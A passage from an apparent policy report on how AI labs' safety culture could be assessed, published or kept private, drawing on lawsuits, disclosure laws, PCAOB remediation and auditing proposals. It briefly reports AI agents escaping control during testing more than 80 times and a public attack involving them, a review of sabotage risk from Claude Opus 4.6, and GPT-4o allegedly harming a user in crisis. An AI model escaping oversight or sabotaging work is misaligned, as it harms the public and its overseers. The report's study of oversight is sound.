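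Other companies have gone backwards in spite of the grades. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index's first edition, and fell from a D to an F. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic kept its C+ regardless, so whatever the reviewers thought of its retreat, the headline grade didn't show it. (The institute calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C in its tables and a C+ in its text, so nobody should put much weight on the letters.)

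The index is also a weak guide to culture, as the institute admits. One indicator covers whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, but the reviewers had to judge this from leaders' behaviour, outside reports and past incidents. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. A company whose staff were too frightened to complain would also have no reports of retaliation. Google DeepMind lost credit over complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent about military contracts, which outsiders know about partly because its staff complained.

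SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores companies' published safety frameworks. Its governance criteria include the company's culture, such as the tone its leaders set and whether staff can speak up. The best overall score in its July 2025 ratings was 35 percent, for Anthropic. Because SaferAI bases its scores on documents, a lab could raise its culture score by adding a page about speaking up, and a lab with an excellent culture that wrote nothing down would get almost no credit. We can't use these scores to test whether labs with better cultures disclose more, because a lab has to disclose in order to score.

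### Rivals, recruits, insurers and investors

INPO's private grades influence utilities partly because their executives believe that one bad plant could ruin them all. AI labs have much less reason to fear being ruined by a rival's failure. American utilities mostly sold power in separate territories when INPO began, whereas the labs sell similar products to the same customers, and a lab may gain contracts and engineers from a rival in trouble. After the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI alone. OpenAI's spokesperson complained in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified. He may well be right about the challenge, but a rival could reasonably conclude that the legal consequences fall on the lab that has the accident.

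The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that several companies' safety commitments now allow looser safeguards if competitors do not apply similar ones. This suggests that the labs worry more about a rival overtaking them than about a rival failing. A worse accident could make them more concerned about each other's failures, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but the Hugging Face attack does not seem to have done so. Sharing a lab's bad grade privately with such competitors would embarrass the lab, but it would also give its rivals useful information.

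An insurer could in principle act on a private rating, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. That insurer has power because its members need the cover. An AI lab has no comparable obligation to insure against the harm its models might do, and insurers have been wary of offering much cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, then valued by investors at $500 billion, had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Such a lab would hardly notice if the premium doubled, and it could carry the risk itself if it lost the policy.

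Insurance that protects directors against shareholder lawsuits looks more promising. Experienced people are reluctant to join the board of a listed company without it, and insurers already ask about governance before setting a price. An insurer that asked to see a lab's confidential culture assessment before a stock offering could probably get it. But the insurer would be pricing the risk of shareholder lawsuits, which overlaps only partly with the risk of a catastrophe.

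Competition for staff gives labs a better reason to care about a public finding, because some researchers choose an employer partly on safety. Current staff already know roughly what the lab's culture is like, so publication would mostly inform recruits. A strong result could greatly help a lab that promotes itself as safety-focused, while a weak one could lead staff to leave, making the next result worse.

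Evidence from NHS staff surveys may not fully apply to AI labs, where staff can own shares. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. A nurse who says in a survey that she is afraid to speak up loses nothing if her trust's score falls, but an engineer with a large shareholding has a personal interest in a flattering published result, even if nobody can trace her answers to her. This motive would be strongest just before a share offering and weaker after staff had sold, so an assessor who intends to publish should avoid surveying staff in the months before a sale.

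Selling shares to the public may also force a lab to disclose some problems. A company that offers shares to the American public has to describe its material risks in its prospectus, and buyers can sue if the prospectus is misleading. A lab would not normally have to attach a culture assessment. But if the assessor had told the board that teams routinely skipped safety checks, a prospectus that said only that teams *might* fail to follow procedures could be misleading.

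### What the law already makes labs disclose

Lawmakers have divided safety information between the public and officials in fairly similar ways. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with its AI Act, while the American laws are compulsory for large developers.

| | What the public can read | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and of reports on models, where these help others to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
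| California's SB 53 | The safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The safety framework | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours |

Labs generally publish their plans and report their failures to officials. California exempts the reports in the right-hand column from its public records law. A lab that redacts its published framework must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

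Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute's panel considers an effective way to influence companies as long as they can't treat the audits as a formality. An auditor who compares a lab's framework with what its teams did would learn something about the lab's habits. But a company whose staff follow every written step can pass an audit of its procedures even if they are afraid to mention anything those steps don't cover.

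None of the three regimes in the table requires a lab to publish an outside assessment of its culture. The EU Code comes closest, because it calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives of a sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns about serious risks. A lab could run such a survey and show the results to the EU's AI Office without publishing them. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

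California's SB 53 deals with safety culture mainly by protecting people who report dangers. Large labs must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027, the state's Attorney General will publish a yearly anonymized summary of whistleblowers' reports. The summary will be a kind of thematic report, though California has so few large labs that readers may guess which one it is about.

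Another provision of SB 53 could matter more for private assessments. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. If a private assessor tells a lab's executives that teams skip the framework's checks when a launch is close, the lab can keep the finding private, but it can no longer safely tell the public that it follows the framework. Private assessment thus makes false reassurances riskier for the lab, a benefit that its defenders rarely mention.

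### California's case against OpenAI

In October 2025 the California Attorney General's Office announced that the state had negotiated concessions from OpenAI, including one ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later the same office sued the company, alleging that it had put other priorities ahead of safety.

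The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies heavily on claims about OpenAI's culture. The attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the "predictable result" of that culture. He says the company assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

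No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case. The state claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or deceptive business practices and that its testing is a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if a court counted a separate violation for every customer the company misled.

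OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports. But the attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Other states also want more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

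In the worked example, the suit has probably made silence riskier, because a lab that tells regulators little can face a complaint that cites its lack of transparency. The suit has also made a weak result more damaging, because the state could use it as evidence. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but OpenAI's lawyers are likely to pay more attention to the second.

The lawyers would have other cases in mind, in which safety warnings were used against a lab. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), published by Tech Justice Law, comes from a private lawsuit about the effect of the model GPT-4o on a user in a mental health crisis. The plaintiff quotes OpenAI safety researchers as warning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and uses this to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous. According to the University of Auckland's *Is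 OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), Florida's attorney general makes a similar argument from OpenAI's internal documents, which he says contain warnings from at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes.

A cautious lawyer could conclude from this that the company should write down as little as possible. But besides citing the warning, the plaintiff in the Lines case alleges that Sam Altman promised to do more and that the company did not follow through. A company that receives a bad finding and fixes the problem has a good answer to that accusation. These plaintiffs also did not need an assessment to make claims about culture, because they found evidence in public remarks, company files and the press. A lab with no systematic evidence of its own may struggle to show that such remarks are unrepresentative.

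### Would a private assessment stay private?

A court can order a lab to hand over an assessment even if the lab and the assessor agreed to keep it confidential. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents through a process called discovery. A judge can limit who reads them, but evidence used at trial often becomes public. If California's suit reaches discovery and OpenAI has a culture assessment, the state will have a strong argument for seeing it.

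The obvious defence is legal privilege, which protects communications between a company and its lawyers that are made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A lab could ask its law firm to hire the assessor and hope that one of these rules covers the report. Capital One tried something like this after hackers stole its customers' data in 2019. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and customers who were suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. The court found that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

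That case shows why privilege is a poor fit for culture assessments. A lab that wants to keep the protection should show the report to as few people as possible and treat it as preparation for litigation, but it has to show the findings to the managers who need to change, and preferably to the staff who supplied them, if it wants to improve its culture.

Companies have also asked courts to recognise a privilege for self-criticism, arguing that nobody will be candid if plaintiffs can read the results. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected this privilege for routine safety reviews and let an injured seaman have the minutes of a cruise ship's safety committee. The judges reasoned that companies have plenty of other motives to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits, and would rarely stop because someone might read the results. The judges in the INPO reports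 case assumed nearly the opposite about companies that volunteer information. In 1996 a California appeal court also declined to recognise the privilege under state law.

Listed companies can be liable under securities law for hiding problems from investors. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would bring scrutiny from regulators. The company kept quiet and reported no material changes to its risks in its next two quarterly filings. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, shareholders sued, and an appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021. Google's parent company later settled for $350 million. A bad finding on culture is vaguer than a software flaw, so shareholders would find it harder to prove that it mattered. But a listed lab would be taking a similar risk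 if it promised investors a strong safety culture while keeping a report to the contrary confidential.

Confidential findings can also leak. The Future of Life Institute says journalists played an important role in the index by exposing practices that companies had not disclosed, and frontier labs get more press attention than almost any other employer. Staff can also lawfully take a finding to the authorities. Federal rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A confidential finding that comes out probably hurts a lab more than one it published itself, because the lab also has to explain why it kept the finding private.

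These factors affect whether a lab has an assessment at all. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which has a 0.3 chance of a weak result, would lose the same 50 if a weak private finding became public. If the chance of a weak finding becoming public is *q*, the private assessment is worth 5 − 15*q* to the lab. When *q* exceeds one third, the lab does better with no assessment, unless somebody penalises it for refusing.

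Legal protection for assessors' reports, like the protection American hospitals have for reports on their own mistakes, would make it less legally risky for a lab to learn about its problems and to publish them. It would also take good evidence away from people a lab has harmed, so the protection should at least lapse if the lab reads the finding and does nothing.

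## Which findings about an AI lab would be harmful to publish?

A lab's lawyers may want to withhold a finding because it could cost the company money, but publishing some true findings would also endanger other people, for instance by helping a thief steal a model or a manager work out which engineer complained. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of ways knowledge can hurt people, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

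Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards ranges from weapon blueprints to spoiled film endings, and he does not estimate how common or serious each harm is. He does not count it as a risk when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, because the information rightly harms the criminal. A lab that loses customers because they learn that it ignores warnings is in a milder version of the same position, and only the lab has a reason to keep the finding quiet.

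### Four kinds of content

The findings below are invented. Each contains something that a lab might ask an assessor to remove.

| Kind of content | Invented finding | Version an assessor could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities | For five months, contractors' accounts kept working after the contractors had left. Engineers knew, but managers would not delay a launch to let them fix it. | Managers put off repairing a known security weakness for five months to protect a launch date. |
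| Trade secrets | Researchers think that training the next model mostly on the current model's answers, starting in March, leaves no time for safety checks. | Researchers think that the schedule for the next model leaves no time for safety checks. |
| Facts that identify staff | The testing team's only biologist said her manager had cut her tests from three weeks to one. | Records show that some safety tests got much less time than planned. |
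| Facts that only embarrass | Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent would hesitate to ask for a launch delay. | The same sentence. |

The case for secrecy is strongest for security weaknesses, because the victims may have nothing to do with the lab. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, patients suffer. The danger mostly ends when the lab repairs the weakness, and removing detail from the published report works well even before then. If the assessor's concern is that managers waited five months to make a repair, the report can include the delay without identifying the vulnerable accounts.

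Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to deal with, because a trick for getting a model to help with a weapon may still work on the next model or on a rival's. Bostrom also distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An assessor may therefore have to leave out both what the model did and how it did it, but she can still report that a manager told a tester to omit a serious result from the launch file.

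Blacking out a passage can increase the risk of harm, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Readers who see a black bar in a paragraph about biology know where to look. Rewriting the sentence in more general terms is usually safer, although the assessor should then disclose somewhere that she has removed details.

Leaked trade secrets mainly harm the lab and its investors. The harm fades fairly quickly, since rivals often make the same discovery or hire the people who made it. Removing technical details nearly always prevents it, because a finding about culture rarely depends on them. The exception is when the finding itself is useful to competitors, who, as Bostrom points out, can also copy a firm's processes and structure. If a lab has found a good way for junior staff to stop a launch, the lab could lose an advantage if the method is published, but everyone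 else should want its rivals to copy it.

Publishing facts that identify staff can hurt the person with the least power to defend herself. Bostrom calls her situation a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target. The risk may outlast her job, because the field is small and her next employer may know her last one. Removing detail often doesn't help. In the invented example, the manager knows whose tests he cut, so deleting the word "biologist" wouldn't protect her. It is better for the assessor to find the same fact in the test schedule and leave out the conversation.

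A finding can also identify the person it criticises, such as the head of research. Leaders have a weaker claim to protection, because how they respond to warnings is part of their job. But the death of headteacher Ruth Perry after an inspection of her school shows that the harm to them can be grave. An assessor should leave out any personal details that the finding doesn't need.

Embarrassment is also a harm. Bostrom includes it in his catalogue of information hazards and notes that reputation makes up a large part of many firms' value, so an embarrassing disclosure can cost billions of dollars. The damage tends to fade once the firm has fixed the fault, but an assessor can't prevent it by removing detail, because the finding itself is embarrassing.

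Bostrom adds that fear of embarrassment can suppress frank discussion, citing a study of the Federal Open Market Committee that predates Hansen and colleagues' work. This is a reason to worry that people will be less candid in the next assessment, but it doesn't make the 58 percent figure itself dangerous.

A simple way to tell whether a finding is dangerous or only embarrassing is to ask whether the lab would publish a flattering version of it. If only 5 percent of researchers would hesitate to ask for a delay, the lab would probably put the figure in its job advertisements, so it can hardly claim that a worse figure must be withheld for security. It would keep a list of working contractor accounts private even if the rest of the finding were flattering. The test is especially useful for findings that contain both dangerous and embarrassing details. A lab that asks to remove the accounts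 from the first example may be tempted to remove the five months as well.

### How published averages can expose people

Publishing only totals does not always protect staff, because readers can sometimes use them to work out how individuals answered. Suppose 40 people in a department answer a question about whether they could delay a launch without harming their careers, and 20 answer unfavourably. The assessor withholds the results of any group with fewer than ten respondents, as the NHS Staff Survey does.

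| | Respondents | Unfavourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 12 | 5 |
| Team B | 12 | 5 |
| Team C | 10 | 4 |
| Team D | withheld | withheld |
| Whole department | 40 | 20 |

The three teams with published results have 34 respondents and 14 unfavourable answers in total. Subtracting these from the department's totals leaves six respondents and six unfavourable answers, so everyone who replied in Team D answered unfavourably. If the team has only six members, their manager can tell from the published figures how each of them answered.

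The usual remedy is to withhold a second team's results as well. Without Team C's results, subtraction shows only that 10 of the 16 people in Teams C and D answered unfavourably, and the number in Team D could be anywhere from zero to six. But readers lose the results of a team that was large enough to report. Team C's manager can also still work out Team D's results if she privately receives her own team's. Publishing a combined figure for the two teams gives readers the same information in a simpler form, but it makes Team C look worse than it is and hides how bad things are in Team D.

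The assessor could instead publish the three teams' results and omit the department's total. Readers who added up the three teams would get 14 out of 34, or 41 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. The department would look healthier than it is because its unhappiest team is missing. This also fails if readers can work out the total from figures for the whole company and its other departments.

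Rounding works badly in groups this small. If the assessor rounds every result to the nearest ten percent, the three teams each show 40 percent and the department shows 50 percent. Only one whole number of people fits each team's figure, and the department's figure means that at least 18 people answered unfavourably. A reader can therefore work out that at least four of the six people in Team D answered unfavourably.

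A stronger method is to add random errors to the published results. The strict form of this method, differential privacy, makes the errors large enough to limit how much any one person's answer can affect those results. *Hashmarks privacy preserving benchmarks for high stakes AI* describes it as corrupting the data with noise while still extracting useful insights. The errors distort results for small groups much more than for large ones. An error of three people changes the result for a company of 2,000 by 0.15 percentage points, but for a team of ten by 30 points. An assessor who uses this method can therefore publish an accurate figure for the lab but almost nothing about its teams.

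People in small groups are also at risk when their employer can see individual answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five at first gave answers that implied more risk than the company's conclusion did, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met that threshold. METR disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

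METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The staff may not have minded, since the question was about a model. Had it been about whether they feared their managers, a message from the company asking them to clarify would have alarmed them. An outside firm should therefore hold the answers, as in the NHS Staff Survey, and also do any follow-up.

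### Who decides what is dangerous

Labs have good reason to want to review a text before publication, because outsiders cannot recognise every hazard. The words "starting in March" may look harmless to an assessor but supply the missing detail to a rival who has already heard the rest. Advocates of more outside scrutiny accept much of this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) calls companies' concerns about security, privacy and intellectual property legitimate. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for giving outside assessors deeper access to models, but lists security and confidentiality among the main challenges.

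Critics reply that a lab can use the same superior knowledge to call anything a hazard, and outsiders who haven't seen the passage can't object. Bostrom takes information hazards more seriously than most people do, but he shares some of this suspicion. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power".

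A lab can also keep a subject out of a report by having it excluded from the agreed scope, which leaves no redaction for readers to notice. MINT Research, which follows the oversight of AI companies, notes that the scope agreed for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training.

The lab knows more than an outside assessor about which details are dangerous, but it also has more reason to exaggerate the danger. It therefore helps if an outsider can read the complete text and comment publicly on what the lab removed. Anthropic allowed this when METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted copy, including five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, and covered the redactions in its review.

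In the later review, which included the survey of 16 employees, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, even though METR wrote that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redaction but no general veto. That distinction would matter even more for a culture assessment, because a lab can redact the first three kinds of content and needs a veto only to suppress the fourth.

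Redaction also does harm when it removes the support for a finding. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, says evaluators should disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. For a culture assessment, this would include how many people the assessors interviewed and who chose the interviewees. Neither fact helps an attacker, so a lab would need a very good reason to redact them.

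### How METR protects labs' secrets

Labs might demand less control if they trusted assessors with confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to accessible only to a few of its staff, according to a published outline of its rules that it describes as accurate on 17 February 2026. Only researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know its abilities or which company made it. They use a codename such as "playful-panda", even with someone who already knows the real name.

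METR also trains new staff by asking them awkward questions in mock conversations. It keeps a log of slips and near misses, and praises people who handle confidential information carefully. INPO would probably like to see these habits at a power plant.

Its list of easy mistakes includes giving a sensitive meeting a revealing calendar name, since the name may appear on a screen outside the room. An assessor of safety culture should worry about that too, because a room booked for "testing team interviews" could expose every source who walks in. Another mistake is to confirm that METR does not have access to a particular model. If its staff deny some rumours and decline to comment on others, a listener can guess which ones are true by the same process of elimination that exposed Team D.

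METR tells its staff not to make sweeping statements about a lab based on non-public information, except in official communications. This rule is sensible for casual conversation, but it would be awkward for a culture assessor, whose findings are broad statements about a lab that rely on non-public information. If the lab can veto the official report, the assessor has nowhere else to state them. METR wrote the outline of these rules itself, so the outline is good evidence of what the rules are but weaker evidence of how well people follow them.

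### The AVERI and Google pilot

Another approach is to keep the secrets from the assessor. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Evaluators did not want Google to see their test questions, because a model could then be trained on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has seen the exam. Google did not want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers a rival would need to copy the model.

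In their joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how they hid both. One side starts a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side checks against the software they agreed on. Then each side uploads its secrets and its code. Either side may hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts may use only approved operations that cannot send data out. After both sides approve the program, it runs and releases the results only to the recipients they agreed on.

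AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused questions from a safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined, which makes the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the questions nor the model's answers. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and a British government institute had used only a public model and public data, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

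AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Google's own services helped to verify the enclave, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all the code because Google could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open components. They add that the main obstacle to such tests is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, since the encryption slows the computing by less than 5 percent.

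According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model. The pilot was meant to test the method, and a small early result could have misled people. Even when a technique protects both sides' secrets, someone still has to agree to publish the conclusion.

The technique would not work for interviews. A program can process a secret without anyone learning it, but an interviewer has to understand what an engineer tells her and can't be made to forget it. Both sides also approve the program before it runs, whereas a good interviewer chooses each question after hearing the last answer. If the lab had to approve every question in advance, it could steer her away from its problems. Finally, the enclave keeps Google and AVERI from learning each other's secrets, but an engineer who describes her manager needs protection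 from her own lab, which may recognise her story however securely the assessor stores it.

An enclave could still do the counting in a culture assessment. It could compare test schedules with launch dates without letting the assessor read either, or total the answers to a staff survey without letting the lab see them. But the assessor would need to decide which totals to release. Even if an enclave had calculated the results for Teams A, B and C securely, any reader could have subtracted them from the department's total to work out the result for the rest of the department.

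## What arrangements lie between secrecy and full publication?

Besides removing dangerous passages, an assessor can delay publication, limit who gets the full version, or keep the findings private if the organisation meets certain conditions. One of the best-documented compromises of this kind applies to the accounting firms that audit American public companies.

### Twelve months to fix the fault

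Until 2002, audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review at about the time frauds came to light at Enron and WorldCom, both Andersen audit clients. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms. The board inspects the largest every year and the rest at least every three years.

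The inspectors check a sample of a firm's audits and examine its quality controls, meaning the training, supervision, incentives and leadership that should make all its audits sound. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits in Part I of its report. Criticisms of the quality controls go into Part II, which starts out private. Under section 104(g)(2) of the act, the PCAOB may not publish such a criticism if the firm deals with it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date.

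Part II is more like a culture assessment, because its criticisms can concern whether partners take responsibility for supervising their staff, or whether auditors are sceptical enough about what a client's managers tell them.

PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes the process. The 12 months start on the date of the final report. PCAOB staff expect the largest firms to send a preliminary plan within 60 days, and every firm must show what it has done by the end of the 12 months. The staff then assess whether the remedy changes anything, addresses the criticism, is adequately designed, has been put into operation, and has worked or probably will. They make a recommendation and the Board decides. If the Board decides against a firm, the firm has 30 days to ask for a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. Unless the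 SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the original criticism.

A firm has to show "substantial, good faith progress" within the year, but doesn't have to fix the problem completely, according to PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*. Later work can count if the firm could not have completed it in that time and had a serious plan. This would be sensible for safety culture, which nobody can repair in 12 months, but it also lets a criticism stay secret while the problem continues.

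PCAOB's 2026 *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper that the Board has not endorsed, compares the remedies of 34 firms. Firms tended to succeed when they combined several measures, such as a new compulsory template, training that nearly everyone attended, and checks on whether people used what they had learned. They tended to fail when they answered a repeated criticism with more training, or simply asserted that their staff took due care. In one unsuccessful case, only two of the seven partners who needed the training attended it.

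The staff also found that a strong remedy can satisfy the Board even if inspectors later find the same fault, but that the Board won't accept a badly designed remedy just because later results are good. So the PCAOB judges effort as well as results. An AI lab could do well on such a test by introducing a new form for safety objections and training everybody to use it, even if researchers still thought objecting was pointless. An assessor who applied this rule to safety culture would need to survey the lab's staff again before agreeing to keep a finding private.

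### Deloitte in 2011

On 17 October 2011 the PCAOB published Part II criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done so for a Big Four accounting firm, according to *A First* (2011), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. Compliance Week said inspectors had found the problems in 2007 but left them out of the public report in 2008. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms* reported that the problems included too little scepticism about what clients' managers said.

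Readers could easily have misunderstood the announcement. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* stresses that publication is a judgement about a firm's progress during the 12 months. It doesn't mean that the firm is worse than its competitors or take account of what the firm did afterwards. The public was therefore learning in 2011 about faults from 2007 that Deloitte had failed to deal with by 2009. When the PCAOB later published more criticisms, Deloitte told Accounting Today that the Board had accepted its remedies for those in its 2008 and 2010 reports.

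The PCAOB still uses the rule. On 1 September 2026 PCAOB (2026) announced that it had added previously private criticisms to two published reports.

Its decisions have often been slow. PCAOB staff slides from the summer of 2026 show that the Board has taken between four months and three years to decide after a firm's 12 months end. The staff propose a target of four to nine months. In the slides' example, inspectors visit a firm in mid-2025, the report is dated March 2026 and the firm has until March 2027. At the slowest historical pace, the public would not see an unresolved criticism until March 2030, more than four and a half years after the inspection. An AI lab could release several generations of models in that time.

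The delay helps the firm because the criticism stays private until the Board acts. A lab and an assessor could agree on the opposite default, in which the finding is published at the deadline unless an independent party has certified the fix. The lab would then have a reason to want a quick decision.

### What firms and clients did

Two studies suggest that the private criticisms had effects before anyone published them. In *No news is bad news*, Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018) studied annually inspected audit firms between 2007 and 2015. Firms charged lower fees after the earliest date on which the PCAOB could have released their Part II, which the researchers interpret as a loss of reputation. Their clients' accounts also improved after that date on two measures, one of which was how often companies had to correct them. Fees rose again three years after the actual release. The threat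 of publication may have prompted the improvement, but the financial crisis at the start of this period also gave clients reasons to demand lower fees.

Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, examined changes in audit firms' market share. After controlling for the previous year's changes, they found no evidence that clients reacted when Part II was published. Firms whose management the PCAOB had criticised had already lost business before publication, after the 12 months they had to fix the problems ended. The researchers conclude that clients knew the contents beforehand.

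Clients could fairly easily find out about the PCAOB's private criticisms of their accounting firm. Each listed company has an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee its auditor, and the law does not stop the firm from telling them about those criticisms. A client briefing by Deloitte lists questions that the PCAOB suggested committees could ask, including which topics were covered in Part II, the private section. Big customers of an AI lab could ask a similar question before signing a contract, but the general public could not, so this kind of disclosure helps those who already have bargaining power.

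Clients may also have left because they noticed poor work themselves. That is plausible, since quality control criticisms do seem to identify weaker auditors. Daniel Aobdia found in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* that firms with more of these deficiencies tended to do lower-quality audits. He also found that after the PCAOB criticised a particular audit, the firm spent more time on that client and did better work, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*.

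None of these studies compares conditional publication with immediate publication, so they can't show which would have improved audits more. In principle, conditional publication has one clear advantage, which is that a lab can keep a bad finding from being published by repairing the fault. This gives the lab a reason to make the repair whenever it would cost less than publication. If the assessor publishes at once, the lab bears the loss from publication whether or not it makes the repair, although a repair might help it in the next assessment.

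This works only if the lab believes the threat. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the assessor would publish, doing nothing has an expected cost of 15, less than the cost of the repair. The repair is worth making only if the lab puts the chance above 40 percent. Before October 2011 the PCAOB had never published such criticisms of a Big Four firm, so Deloitte may well have thought the risk was small.

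### Private arguments over public results

Accounting firms can also contest the public half of the report. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft, and the Board can revise it before publication. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that firms used this process to have findings removed. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20 percent in the 2024 inspections to 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 28 to 5 percent.

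The author finds the speed of the improvement implausible. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks. All four had carried the same date the year before, so the spread might mean that some firms had lodged challenges. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and a large law firm was advising that there had never been a better time to challenge the findings.

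The author admits this is speculation, and the audits may really have improved. But the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't find out. An assessor of AI labs could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing the number of findings it dropped or softened after hearing from the lab.

### Auditors who see the secrets and publish their conclusions

Under another arrangement, outsiders get the conclusions promptly but not the material behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI companies. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the institute that ran the double-blind test with Google. The paper argues that transparency alone can't give the public good reason to trust a lab, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Independent auditors would therefore study non-public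 evidence, check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the organisation, and the proposal calls for leading companies to reach it soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

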